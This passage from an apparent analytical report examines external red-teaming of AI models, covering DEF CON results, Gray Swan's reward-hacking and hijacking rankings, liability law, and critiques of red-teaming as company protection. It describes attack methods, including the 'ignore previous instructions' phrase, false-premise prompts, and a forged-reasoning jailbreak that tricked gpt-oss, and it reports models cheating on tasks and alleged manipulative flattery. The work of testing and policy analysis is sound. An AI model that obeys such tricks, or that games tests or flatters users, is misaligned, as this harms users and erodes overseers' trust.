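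Telling a model to ignore its previous instructions, a famous trick at the time, failed in all 580 attempts. Asking a question that contained a false assumption worked much better. One participant asked how the world economy was affected by Qatar being the biggest producer of iron, and the chatbot discussed Qatar's large reserves of high-quality ore, although Qatar produces no significant amount of iron. The success of false assumptions was the most useful result because an ordinary user with a mistaken belief could get the same kind of answer by accident.

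AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence organised the event. The White House sponsored it and helped with the design, the National Science Foundation supported it, and the company Scale AI built the testing platform. Humane Intelligence led the design of the tasks "in equal partnership" with the AI companies, the White House and civil society groups. Mislove (2023) wrote in *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, a piece for the White House, that the companies were also due to receive the data before outside researchers did.

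Employees of Cohere and Google co-wrote the final report, and every design partner could review it in advance. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces its summary, which describes the analysis as independent. The data did not identify which company's model had given each answer, so readers could learn that chatbots invent laws but not whose chatbot did it most. Anonymity may have been necessary to get eight competitors to take part, but it removed most of the pressure that a public test can put on a company.

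Mislove wrote that the event showed how external red-teaming can identify "novel AI risks". That seems too strong, since the organisers had named a harm in each of the 21 tasks beforehand. The false-assumption result was a new insight into a familiar problem. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024) reports that the organisers of the 2024 event moved away from one-off prompts and tried to simulate a realistic evaluation.

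### Gray Swan's tracker and its customers

Some outside testers now publish rankings that name the companies. On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan (2026) launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares models on 17 benchmarks. One of them measures *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a good score by cheating instead of doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 per cent of cases across 25 scenarios, while xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent.

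Models rank differently on different tests. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models were the hardest to hijack with hidden instructions. Attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against them 2.3 and 2.5 per cent of the time, compared with 94.3 per cent for an Nvidia model that anyone can download. Buyers and AI companies can use these comparisons, which METR avoided in its report on internal models.

Gray Swan says that it pays for its public evaluations itself, has full editorial control and publishes a policy on conflicts of interest. It needs such a policy because it does business with many of the companies it ranks.

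- OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and ByteDance are all clients, according to Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*.
- Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes for its autumn contest, as the Fortune journalist Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports.
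- Nvidia helped to develop 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks.
- Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and chairs the committee that can halt OpenAI's launches.

Gray Swan also raised $40 million from investors in May 2026 and promoted the funding round by citing its appearance in 11 system cards (Gray Swan, 2026). The money makes it less dependent on any one client, but the investors presumably want it to keep its clients.

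The results don't look like an attempt to please customers, since Google and xAI both did very badly on cheating and Nvidia's model came last on hijacking. Kolter's position at OpenAI is more troubling, because OpenAI did best on cheating. CheatBench, a rival ranking that the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published in October, provides a partial check. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the lowest cheating rate, at 11 per cent, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 at 39 per cent. Grok and Gemini were again far behind, at 78 and 75 per cent.

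The two rankings therefore agree about Grok and Gemini but not about OpenAI, whose models could have come no higher than third on CheatBench. The tests used different scenarios and may have covered different model versions, so the disagreement isn't evidence of bias. But it is a good reason for a third group to repeat Gray Swan's test, which is easier to do because Gray Swan lets anyone examine and reuse its results.

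### The case against public testing

Criminals as well as engineers can learn from a published attack. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that people post many jailbreaks on social media, sometimes irresponsibly. The usual 90-day secrecy period comes from software security, where a company can often repair the code and send out an update. A weakness that several models share may take longer to fix, and nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. A central collection of unrepaired flaws would also be an attractive target for thieves, which is why FLARE-AI doesn't store the reports it sends.

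Public testing also produces many reports of little value. Judges at DEF CON accepted fewer than half of the submissions, and many of those they accepted showed only that a chatbot in 2023 was bad at maths. Company staff who sort through hundreds of such reports have less time for a serious one. A longer submission form would help them, but it would also discourage people from reporting. Better coordination between companies could at least reduce duplicates, since several could work from the same report.

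The most serious objection to uninvited testing is that it comes too late. If a model can help somebody build a weapon, someone should find out before millions of people can use it, and testers may need a helpful-only version that no company should give to strangers. For these dangers, uninvited testing is a poor substitute for invited testing. It is better suited to finding plagiarism, bias and false answers, which do real but limited harm to early victims and which companies have less incentive to look for.

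Findings that come too late for one launch can still affect the next. Gray Swan's researchers turned the results of the 2025 contest into a benchmark, and the company says AI developers now use its benchmarks to test models before releasing them.

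## How testing changes a company's legal position

After an AI product hurts somebody, the record of who tested it and what they found may end up in court. The legal protection a company gets from testing can take four forms, and a company can have any one without the others. Test results may help persuade a court that the company was careful. Testing may satisfy a statute that requires it. A law may require courts to presume that a company with a good test result was careful. And a company may be able to withhold bad results from the people suing it. Most of the relevant lawsuits are in the United States, where injury law varies from state to state.

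### Evidence of reasonable care

To win a negligence case, an injured person has to show that the company owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would have, and caused the injury. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that failing to take a precaution is careless if the precaution costs less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the size of the loss.

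Suppose a company sells a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. There is a 10 per cent chance that it has a fault that makes it confuse two kinds of insulin. The fault would injure three people a year, at a cost of $5 million each, or $15 million in total. A safeguard against it would cost $2 million.

Without a test, the expected loss is 10 per cent of $15 million, or $1.5 million. That is less than the $2 million cost of the safeguard, so the company could argue that leaving it out was reasonable. But suppose the company could hire doctors to red-team the chatbot for $100,000, and that they would find the fault if it existed. Testing first, and adding the safeguard only if they found the fault, would cost $100,000 plus 10 per cent of $2 million, or $300,000 on average. By Hand's reasoning, the company would then be careless not to test. If it tests and finds the fault, it has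 to weigh $2 million against a loss of $15 million, and has hardly any argument left for launching without the safeguard.

Juries rarely make such calculations, and nobody knows the probabilities this precisely. But the example shows why testing can help or hurt a company, depending on what the company does next. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey reached a similar conclusion in a 2024 RAND report on American injury law and AI, writing that developers who neglect the industry's leading safety practices, including rigorous red-teaming, may substantially increase their exposure to lawsuits.

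Following industry practice doesn't always protect a company from liability. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios lost their barges in a storm that a weather broadcast would have warned them about. Few tugs had such radios, but Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owners responsible anyway, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. An AI company that gives outsiders four days with a model could likewise lose in court even if it proves that its rivals do the same.

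Evidence of care also matters less in *strict product liability*, where the main question is whether the product was defective, since even a careful company can sell a defective product. Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot is a product for this purpose. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed to the extent that they concerned the design of its app rather than the ideas its chatbots expressed.

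### Compliance with a statute

Complying with a statute protects a company from the statute's penalties but rarely ends an injury lawsuit, because American courts generally treat safety rules as a minimum and let juries decide that a reasonable company would have done more. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) explicitly preserves all duties and remedies under other laws, so a company could pass the audit the act requires and still lose a lawsuit brought by someone its model injured.

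The act also penalises a large developer for breaking its own published safety framework. A framework that promises outsiders 20 working days with every new model therefore creates a legal risk that one promising "appropriate external input" does not. Company lawyers will probably prefer the vaguer wording, which also gives an auditor less to check.

### Presumptions and defences

A legislature can protect a company more directly by changing what each side has to prove. Normally the injured person has to prove the company was careless. Under a *rebuttable presumption* of reasonable care, the court assumes the company was careful unless the injured person produces evidence to overturn the assumption. This helps the company because most of the evidence is in its own files.

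Under an early version of California's bill SB 813, private organisations designated by the state's attorney general would have certified AI models. According to BillTrack50, certification would have given a model's developer a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care in civil cases.

The final law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, is much weaker. Under its text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the fact that an audit took place under one of the state's recognised standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, whether or not the company did well. The company could tell a jury about a good audit, and the injured person could presumably bring up a bad one.

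Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, argues in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that it is almost entirely unresolved who is liable when a system passes an evaluation and later causes harm. It adds that businesses using AI can't yet rely on evaluations as part of a legal defence. That seems a little too strong, since a court can treat an evaluation as evidence of care without any special rule. But nobody can tell a company in advance how much weight a court will give the evaluation.

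### Secrecy

Contracts often limit what evaluators can publish, but those limits don't bind a court. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and from third parties such as a testing firm, through a process called *discovery*. The judge may order everyone to keep trade secrets from the public, but the injured person's lawyers would still see them.

*Lawyer-client privilege* is stronger. It lets a company withhold confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, but not the underlying facts, as the Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981). If a chatbot confused two kinds of insulin in a test, an engineer can't refuse to say so just because they told the company's lawyer.

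American courts also protect many documents that a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. Capital One tried to use this protection after a 2019 data breach. The bank's lawyers had overseen an investigation by the security firm Mandiant, but a court ordered the bank to give Mandiant's report to the customers who were suing. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant for such work, and the court concluded that it would have commissioned a similar report even without a lawsuit. Routine red-teaming before a launch looks even more like ordinary business, so sending the results through a lawyer probably won't keep them secret.

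A company also cannot easily keep its tests secret while using them as evidence that it took care. If it shows the jury one favourable report, the judge may require it to hand over other reports on the same subject, including some it could otherwise have withheld.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive may make it riskier for companies to withhold evidence. It covers software and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. If a company fails to disclose evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the company can try to prove otherwise.

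### When a test proves that the company knew

The best-known American example of a company's tests being used as evidence against it is the Ford Pinto case. In 1972 a Pinto caught fire after another car hit it from behind, killing the driver and badly burning a 13-year-old passenger. Ford's crash tests had shown that the fuel system was vulnerable in such collisions, and there was evidence that the company could have fixed it cheaply. The jury awarded $125 million in *punitive damages*, which are added to the victim's compensation to punish the defendant. The trial judge reduced them to $3.5 million, and an appeal court upheld that amount in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981).

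Knowledge matters because punitive damages usually require more than carelessness. In California, an injured person can qualify for them by, among other ways, proving that the company consciously disregarded other people's safety. A red-teamer's report can help prove this even if the red-teamer was partly wrong, because it is evidence of what the company had heard. Nathan Labenz, for example, emailed OpenAI after each update to report that GPT-4 would still trick people into revealing sensitive information. If a criminal had used GPT-4 to defraud someone that way, the victim's lawyers would have wanted those emails as evidence that OpenAI had been warned.

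This can give companies a reason to avoid learning about risks. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner argued in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997) that American law rewarded chemical companies for not testing. People who fell ill had to prove that a chemical was the cause, and they often had no evidence if its maker had never studied it.

AI companies benefit less from ignorance, because a person harmed by a chatbot may have the whole conversation, and anyone can test a model that is on sale and send the company the results. But Wagner's argument still applies to harms that leave no such record and to models that only the company's staff use.

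Requiring companies to publish their test results can discourage them from testing. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell found in a 2012 model that companies may investigate risks more if disclosure is voluntary, because they can stay silent about bad news. A law can avoid this by requiring companies to run the tests as well as publish the results.

### Three companies and one injury

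Suppose three companies, Ash, Beech and Cedar, each sell a chatbot with the insulin fault, and each has a customer who ends up in hospital because of it.

Ash never tested its chatbot, so the customer's lawyers have no damaging memo to find, and punitive damages would be hard to win unless Ash had avoided testing on purpose. But the main American summary of product liability law, the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, treats a seller as knowing whatever reasonable testing would have revealed. Ash's best reply is that a reasonable test would have missed the fault. That reply is strong if the mistake occurs once in 100,000 conversations, because a doctor who spends 40 hours on the chatbot would probably never see it, but weak if it occurs once in 50. There is no settled standard for how much testing of a language model is reasonable, so both sides would have to rely heavily on expert witnesses.

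Beech hired doctors, found the fault, added a safeguard and asked the doctors to try again. The customer later phrased a question in a way that nobody had tried. Beech is in the best position of the three on negligence, since its records show that it looked for danger and acted on what it found. The customer's lawyers would use the same records to argue that Beech knew about this kind of mistake and should have tried more phrasings. The customer could also sue in strict product liability, where Beech's care would help less.

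If Beech had added the safeguard only after the customer's injury, federal courts and most state courts would not let the customer use that repair to prove negligence. The rule is meant to avoid discouraging repairs. California's rule doesn't cover strict product liability, so a customer there could use the repair to support that claim.

Cedar also hired doctors, but it launched the chatbot with the fault still in it. Its position is probably the worst, and punitive damages become a serious possibility. It could still have a defence if the safeguard would also have blocked thousands of correct answers to people with diabetes, and if Cedar had clearly warned users to check every dose with a pharmacist. A court would want to know whether Cedar reasoned this way before the launch or only after it was sued. A dated document explaining the decision could help Cedar, but an email complaining that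 the doctors were holding up the launch could badly damage its defence.

The hardest question in Cedar's case is how specific its knowledge had to be. Every leading AI company releases models with known weaknesses, and many describe those weaknesses in a system card. OpenAI, for example, published its estimate of the risk that hidden instructions would hijack GPT-6 Astra. If every recorded flaw counted as conscious disregard for safety, no company could release a model and document it honestly. A court would probably consider how serious the flaw was, how likely it was to hurt someone, and whether a practical fix existed, but courts have had few chances to apply such tests to AI.

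### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

*Raine v. OpenAI* is an early attempt to use an AI company's testing record against it. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. For months, he had talked to ChatGPT about his plans. The allegations below are not court findings.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI cut GPT-4o's planned safety testing from months to a week so it could launch before a Google product. Rushed testing doesn't prove negligence by itself. The parents would also have to show that proper testing would have found the problem and led to a change that could have prevented Adam's death.

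The complaint also alleges that OpenAI first tested GPT-4o's responses to self-harm with single questions, and that the model scored 100 per cent in one category. When OpenAI later tested the same model with longer conversations, which are closer to how people use ChatGPT, the score fell to 73.5 per cent. The parents rely on OpenAI's own published results. If they are right, the later test shows that OpenAI improved its methods, but also that a more realistic test had been possible. OpenAI could answer that methods improve over time and that a jury should judge it by what a reasonable company knew in May 2024.

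Adam's parents also allege in their complaint that OpenAI's automated systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content. These flags came from use of the product rather than from testing, but they too are evidence of what the company could have known. In October 2025 the parents amended the complaint to allege intentional misconduct, claiming that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its rules on conversations about suicide.

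OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 answer, saying that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken the company's terms of use, which prohibit getting around its safeguards. Plaintiffs in seven more California lawsuits filed that month accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously flattering and manipulative.

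The external red-teaming of GPT-4o could help either side in such cases. OpenAI can point to the number and variety of its testers. Plaintiffs can point to the company's published remark that early users had expressed a bond with the model, and ask why it launched the product before studying the long-term effects of such bonds.

### What the rules require

By December 2026 several laws and agreements mentioned outside evaluators, but none guaranteed a tested company protection from an injury lawsuit.

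| Rule | Status | Who chooses the outsider | What becomes public | Shield for the company in an injury lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | The company | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk | None |
| California's SB 53 | In force | The company, if it uses one | Its safety framework and a summary of outsiders' involvement | None |
| Illinois's SB 315 | In force from January 2027, with audits from 2028 | The company | A summary and a redacted audit report | None |
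| California's SB 813 | Signed, voluntary | The company | The state's criteria for verifiers, with no duty to publish results | An audit counts as evidence |
| California's AB 1405 | Signed, with a registry due by 2029 | The company | Details of registered auditors, while the audit report goes to the company | None in the official digest |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | The company, with federally licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Summaries and redacted reports | None, though verifiers get immunity |
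| White House accord | Voluntary | The company | Left open | None |

The rules differ least in the third column. None of them includes the random draw used in the reform of Gujarat's pollution audits.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing. The act recommends outside evaluators but lets developers do the testing themselves, NPR reports. Companies that sign the stricter Code of Practice must give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time, as MINT Research notes.

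A company doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as one that has already passed the code's assessment. It also doesn't need them if it searched early and found nobody qualified, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. Both exceptions are sensible, but with so few evaluators available, companies may find the second easy to use.

A company can rely on the code to show regulators that it complies with the AI Act, although following the code isn't conclusive proof. This statutory protection doesn't settle whether the company owes money to anyone it harmed.

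California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and to say in their launch reports how far outsiders took part. It doesn't require them to hire outside assessors. Companies that break the law's publication rules, make prohibited deceptive statements or depart from their own frameworks risk penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Recording Law's *California AI Laws and Regulation (2026)* (2026). Only the attorney general can enforce the law.

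Illinois's SB 315 makes audits compulsory. Advocates had wanted the same in California and New York, but neither state's law included it (MultiState, *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*). The Illinois bill passed the state House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). It became law in July 2026 despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

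From 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year. The company may pay the auditor, but payment can't depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor sees unredacted documents, but the company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a redacted version and describe the reasons for the redactions. The state also gets only the redacted version.

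This is much closer to a real audit than most outside testing of AI, because there is a stated standard to check against. But much of that standard is a framework the company writes itself, and a company could follow a weak framework perfectly. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and with its framework, and doesn't have to test a model.

The penalties are also modest. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. A published report describing serious failures might cost a company more than the fine, since customers, investors and injured people could all read it.

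The law also covers only catastrophic risks, which it defines as the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm alleged in *Raine* is far outside this definition.

SB 813, a California law from September 2026, requires a state agency to develop criteria by 2028 for designating independent verification organisations. Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the framework voluntary, and the law does not require any company to hire a verifier. Verifiers may charge market rates to the companies they assess. They must report each year on their own methods and funding, and the agency can develop grounds for removing them, such as conflicts of interest.

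AB 1405 regulates auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 2029 only registered auditors will be able to sell audits covered by the law, and anyone can report an auditor for misconduct. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, but legislators weakened this rule. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, though it also prohibits audits by people whose other ties could reasonably be expected to impair their independence.

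CNBC reports that Anthropic supported both bills in August and that OpenAI endorsed them the day Newsom signed them. One law is voluntary and the other mainly regulates auditors, which makes the companies' support easier to understand.

**The FRONTIER Act.** Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced this federal bill in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in a House committee. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require annual compliance audits like those in Illinois. The very largest developers would also have to hire a federally licensed verifier to judge both whether they had followed their own rules and whether their safeguards were adequate.

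The company would still choose its verifier, but it would have less control over what happened next. The verifier would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months, and would have to describe any limits on its access. Officials could challenge excessive redactions. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. That risk would give the verifier a reason to be strict with a paying client, which most evaluators' contracts do not provide.

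The bill protects the verifier from lawsuits far more than it protects the company. Somebody harmed in a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, not carelessness, and would need clear and convincing evidence. The argument for this is that hardly any evaluator could afford to insure itself against a disaster. Fathom, which helped draft the bill according to CNBC, says that open-ended liability discourages people from entering the field.

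Developers get no such immunity, but a favourable report could still help them in court. The verifier has to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, given their probability and size. Juries make a similar comparison in negligence cases, and they might well defer to a federally licensed expert who had already done so.

The bill would also stop states from enforcing their own rules on AI audits and safety disclosures, which would probably end the Illinois audits. It preserves laws that apply to everyone, so ordinary negligence cases should survive. A company might still argue that a lawsuit over its failure to warn of a catastrophic risk amounts to a state disclosure rule. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a medical device maker, though under a differently worded law.

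**The White House accord.** On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a one-page document at the White House. Among other things, they pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on assessing their safety practices. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". CNBC notes that it is still unclear who should fund the evaluators, how much access they will get and whom they will report to.

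The accord gives nobody a legal defence, but it could still matter in a lawsuit. A company that never hired an outside evaluator would find it harder to argue that its choice was reasonable after six of the industry's largest companies had promised the president to work with one.

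## The argument that external red-teaming mainly protects the company

A company that hires a well-known evaluator gains something in court and in public, whether or not the evaluator's findings ever change a model. Critics suspect that much of external red-teaming comes down to this. They usually make the case in pieces, but put together it runs roughly as follows:

1. The company sets the scope of the testing.
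2. It favours harms that could embarrass it or get it sued over harms that nobody has named.
3. Nothing obliges it to act on what the testers find.
4. It advertises the exercise anyway.
5. Therefore the practice mainly protects the company.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises alone. Suppose a restaurant owner hires a hygiene consultant, decides which parts of the kitchen the consultant sees, worries most about food-poisoning lawsuits, is free to ignore the advice, and puts a notice about the inspection in the window. All four premises are true of this restaurant, yet its customers may still get ill less often. Whether the conclusion holds for AI companies therefore depends largely on how far each premise applies to them and on what "mainly" means.

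### "Silver bullet or security theater?"

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?*, by Feffer, Sinha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2024), is the best-known academic critique of red-teaming. It examines six public cases, five run by AI companies and one held at DEF CON in 2023. It also surveys 104 research papers and analyses comments that companies and others sent to NIST, the US standards agency.

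Testers found harmful or risky behaviour in all six cases, and none ended with a decision not to release the model. The organisers published specific examples of what testers found in only three cases, and nobody published the full cost. Outsiders often couldn't tell whether a company had fixed the problems. Feffer and colleagues warn that red-teaming could become "approval-stamping", in which a company cites the test as assurance without saying what the testers found or what the company fixed.

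The paper's verdict is milder than its subtitle suggests. It says that using red-teaming as an answer to every safety concern verges on theatre. But it accepts that companies may do good work in private, and it reports that red-teaming in every case revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Its cases also mix internal with external testing, and all of them are from 2023 or earlier. The paper is good evidence that the public couldn't judge these exercises, but much weaker evidence that they were useless.

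### Does the company set the scope?

The argument is mostly right. OpenAI's rules for METR's review of the gpt-oss tests show how tightly a company can limit an outside review. METR could recommend additional tests or better ways to bring out the model's dangerous abilities, but each recommendation had to concern catastrophic risk and be something OpenAI could do within 14 business days. OpenAI had also invited suggestions for safeguards in an earlier version of the guidelines. METR did not evaluate whether OpenAI should release the model.

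In the company's defence, somebody has to set a scope, since a tester with 40 hours can't examine everything. Outsiders also have more freedom in some projects. For GPT-5, OpenAI let outside teams use their own methods to test subjects from deception to planning laboratory experiments.

Critics can reply that choosing a method is different from choosing a question. An evaluator that may measure a model's knowledge of virology however it likes still can't decide to study whether the model makes lonely people lonelier. This seems largely right, although METR's broad access at Anthropic is an exception. The first premise therefore holds in a weaker form, in which the company usually chooses the question and outsiders increasingly choose how to answer it.

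### Does fear of lawsuits choose the harms?

Some red-teaming is openly about liability. DLA Piper's *Legal red teaming, one year in* (2025) describes the law firm's method, which uses law and regulation as the basis for attacks on a model. IAPP's *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems* explains that a company has the clearest path to keeping results privileged when the main purpose of the testing is to check compliance with particular laws or find outputs that could create liability. This gives lawyers a reason to steer tests toward liability, though a company may not act on it.

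Testers who have spoken publicly tend to describe other concerns. Paul Röttger, who tested GPT-4, told Sifted that the "risk surface is massive" and that unknown risks would emerge as more people used such models. Roya Pakzad, who tested it in Farsi, told the Financial Times (2023) she worried about the loss of linguistic diversity. Leonard Tang, whose firm Haize Labs tested GPT-4o, complained to Sherwood News about conflicts of interest, saying nobody could take the leading companies "at their face value" when they called their own models the safest. None of the three said that concerns about liability had set the testing agenda.

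York University's *Fit for Deployment?* describes a red-teaming exercise in which the team extracted what looked like fragments of a model's training data. The writer, who took part, thought of the European right to have personal data erased, and feared that without legal expertise in the room the team would have filed the result under "problematic outputs".

The claim that fear of lawsuits decides what outsiders test is still a guess. These accounts don't refute it, because testers may not know why a company chose their topics, and many have signed nondisclosure agreements.

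Embarrassing harms may also receive more attention because they are easy to study. Of the 104 papers that Feffer and colleagues surveyed, 69 dealt only with harms that people define differently, such as hate speech, while 19 dealt only with harms that nearly everyone agrees on, such as leaking private information. Offensive text is what a company's publicity department would worry about, but many of these researchers worked at universities and had no product to defend. In one of the company cases, crowdworkers with limited time kept returning to the same kind of harm because the model produced it so readily.

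The other half of the premise, that companies neglect harms nobody has named, has better support, because their safety frameworks contain almost nothing about how to look for such harms. OpenAI's gpt-oss contest is the hardest case to reconcile with this claim.

### The gpt-oss challenge

On 5 August 2025, the day it released gpt-oss, OpenAI opened a public contest to find flaws in the smaller version of the model. Under the rules in *Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), each team could submit up to five previously unreported flaws, found by any method except retraining the model, and ten winners would receive $50,000 each. The judges came from the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and Anthropic as well as OpenAI. More than 5,900 people took part, according to MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025).

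Spending half a million dollars on the contest suggests that OpenAI wants to hear about unknown problems. But Jen Weedon, who used to lead red-teaming at the games company Niantic, objected that the contest put little emphasis on known harms, such as sexual images of children, misinformation, and attachments to chatbots that could end in tragedy. In *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* (2025), Weedon asked whether such exercises really examine risk or mostly fulfil "externally imposed accountability rituals".

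The contest's scoring gives this objection some force. Judges gave each flaw up to 10 points each for severity, the number of people it could affect, novelty, how reliably others could reproduce it, and the insight behind the method. A flaw that was already known, if the judges had admitted it, could therefore have scored lower than a less severe one that was new.

| | Known flaw that seriously harms millions | New flaw that slightly annoys a few people |
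|---|---|---|
| Severity | 5 | 1 |
| Breadth | 5 | 1 |
| Novelty | 0 | 10 |
| Reproducibility | 10 | 10 |
| Method | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 25 | 27 |

If the five scores count equally, the annoyance ranks first. That is reasonable for a research contest, because it would be a waste to pay $50,000 for something the organizers could look up, but it would be a very bad way to decide what to fix first.

But the critics' argument has a problem too. If a company that tests for known harms is protecting itself by ignoring unknown ones, and the reverse is true of a company that pays people to look for unknown harms, then no choice of target could count in a company's favour and the charge would be impossible to test.

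I think Weedon has a way out of this, because part of the complaint was about missing information.

OpenAI had not made clear which flaws it already knew about, or whether it had dealt with them. A company that published this information could pay people to find new flaws without inviting the same objection. Weedon also called the contest "meaningful progress" and commended OpenAI for seeking outside help.

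The search for new flaws was also less open than it sounds, because the rules listed nine topics of interest, including deception, sabotage and *sandbagging*, in which a model hides its abilities during a test. Researchers had been discussing all nine for some time, so most contestants were probably looking for new examples of familiar problems.

The results came too late for copies of gpt-oss that people had already downloaded, but they could still help with later models and OpenAI's other products. ndurner's *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* describes an entry, presented at the closing workshop, whose creators added forged reasoning to their prompt, such as a note that a user with a lucky coin may receive restricted information. The model apparently treated the note as its own reasoning about OpenAI's policy and complied. The same trick worked on o4-mini, which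 OpenAI had not released for download and could therefore still protect.

OpenAI pays for attacks on known dangers as well. It offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got GPT-5 to answer ten questions about biological and chemical risks. A later programme pays up to $7,500 for consistently reproducible reports of flaws in OpenAI's products that could lead to material harm, according to SecurityWeek.

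Slow harms, such as dependence on a chatbot, don't fit any of these programmes. The second premise would be more accurate if it said that companies favour harms a tester can demonstrate in a single report, whether embarrassing or unfamiliar.

### Advice that binds no one

The third premise is largely true, since no outside tester is publicly known to have blocked a major launch. The usual reply is that a company can take advice without being forced to, as OpenAI did in the gpt-oss review. It could have ignored all 17 of METR's recommendations, but it reported adopting nine. METR had marked six recommendations as urgent and judged that OpenAI had carried out five of them and partly addressed the sixth. In response to one recommendation, OpenAI trained the model on laboratory protocols containing deliberate errors, to better approximate what a malicious user could achieve by doing the same.

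In the sixth, METR asked for clear criteria for deciding when a model's abilities count as "High", the level at which OpenAI's framework calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI answered that it makes this judgement holistically. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risk but did not share them. OpenAI therefore took advice on how to run the test but withheld the information outsiders needed to judge whether the result called for stronger safeguards.

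External testers can't force a company to fix a flaw, but publicizing it sometimes gets the company to act. Feffer and colleagues recount how researchers told OpenAI about a way to make ChatGPT reveal its training data. OpenAI made the attack harder only after the researchers published it, 90 days after reporting it to the company. That change protected the people whose data was at risk. OpenAI also changed its terms of use to forbid the attack, which mainly protected the company.

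### Advertising and the Sora protest

Companies hardly dispute the fourth premise. Ahmad and colleagues list "enhancing public trust" among the benefits of red-teaming, and say that independent experts reduce "real or perceived conflicts of interest". Gillespie and colleagues point out that OpenAI featured red-teaming prominently on the launch page when it announced its video generator Sora in early 2024.

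That November, a group of artists with early access to Sora protested by putting a tool online that let anyone make videos with the unreleased model. *Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction* (Elwes, 2024) reproduces their open letter to "corporate AI overlords". The artists wrote that OpenAI had promised to make them "early testers, red teamers and creative partners", but they now believed it was luring them into "art washing", which meant telling the world that Sora was useful to artists. They objected to working unpaid for a company valued at $150 billion and to needing OpenAI's approval before sharing any video. OpenAI cut off access after three hours, after the public had made 217 videos.

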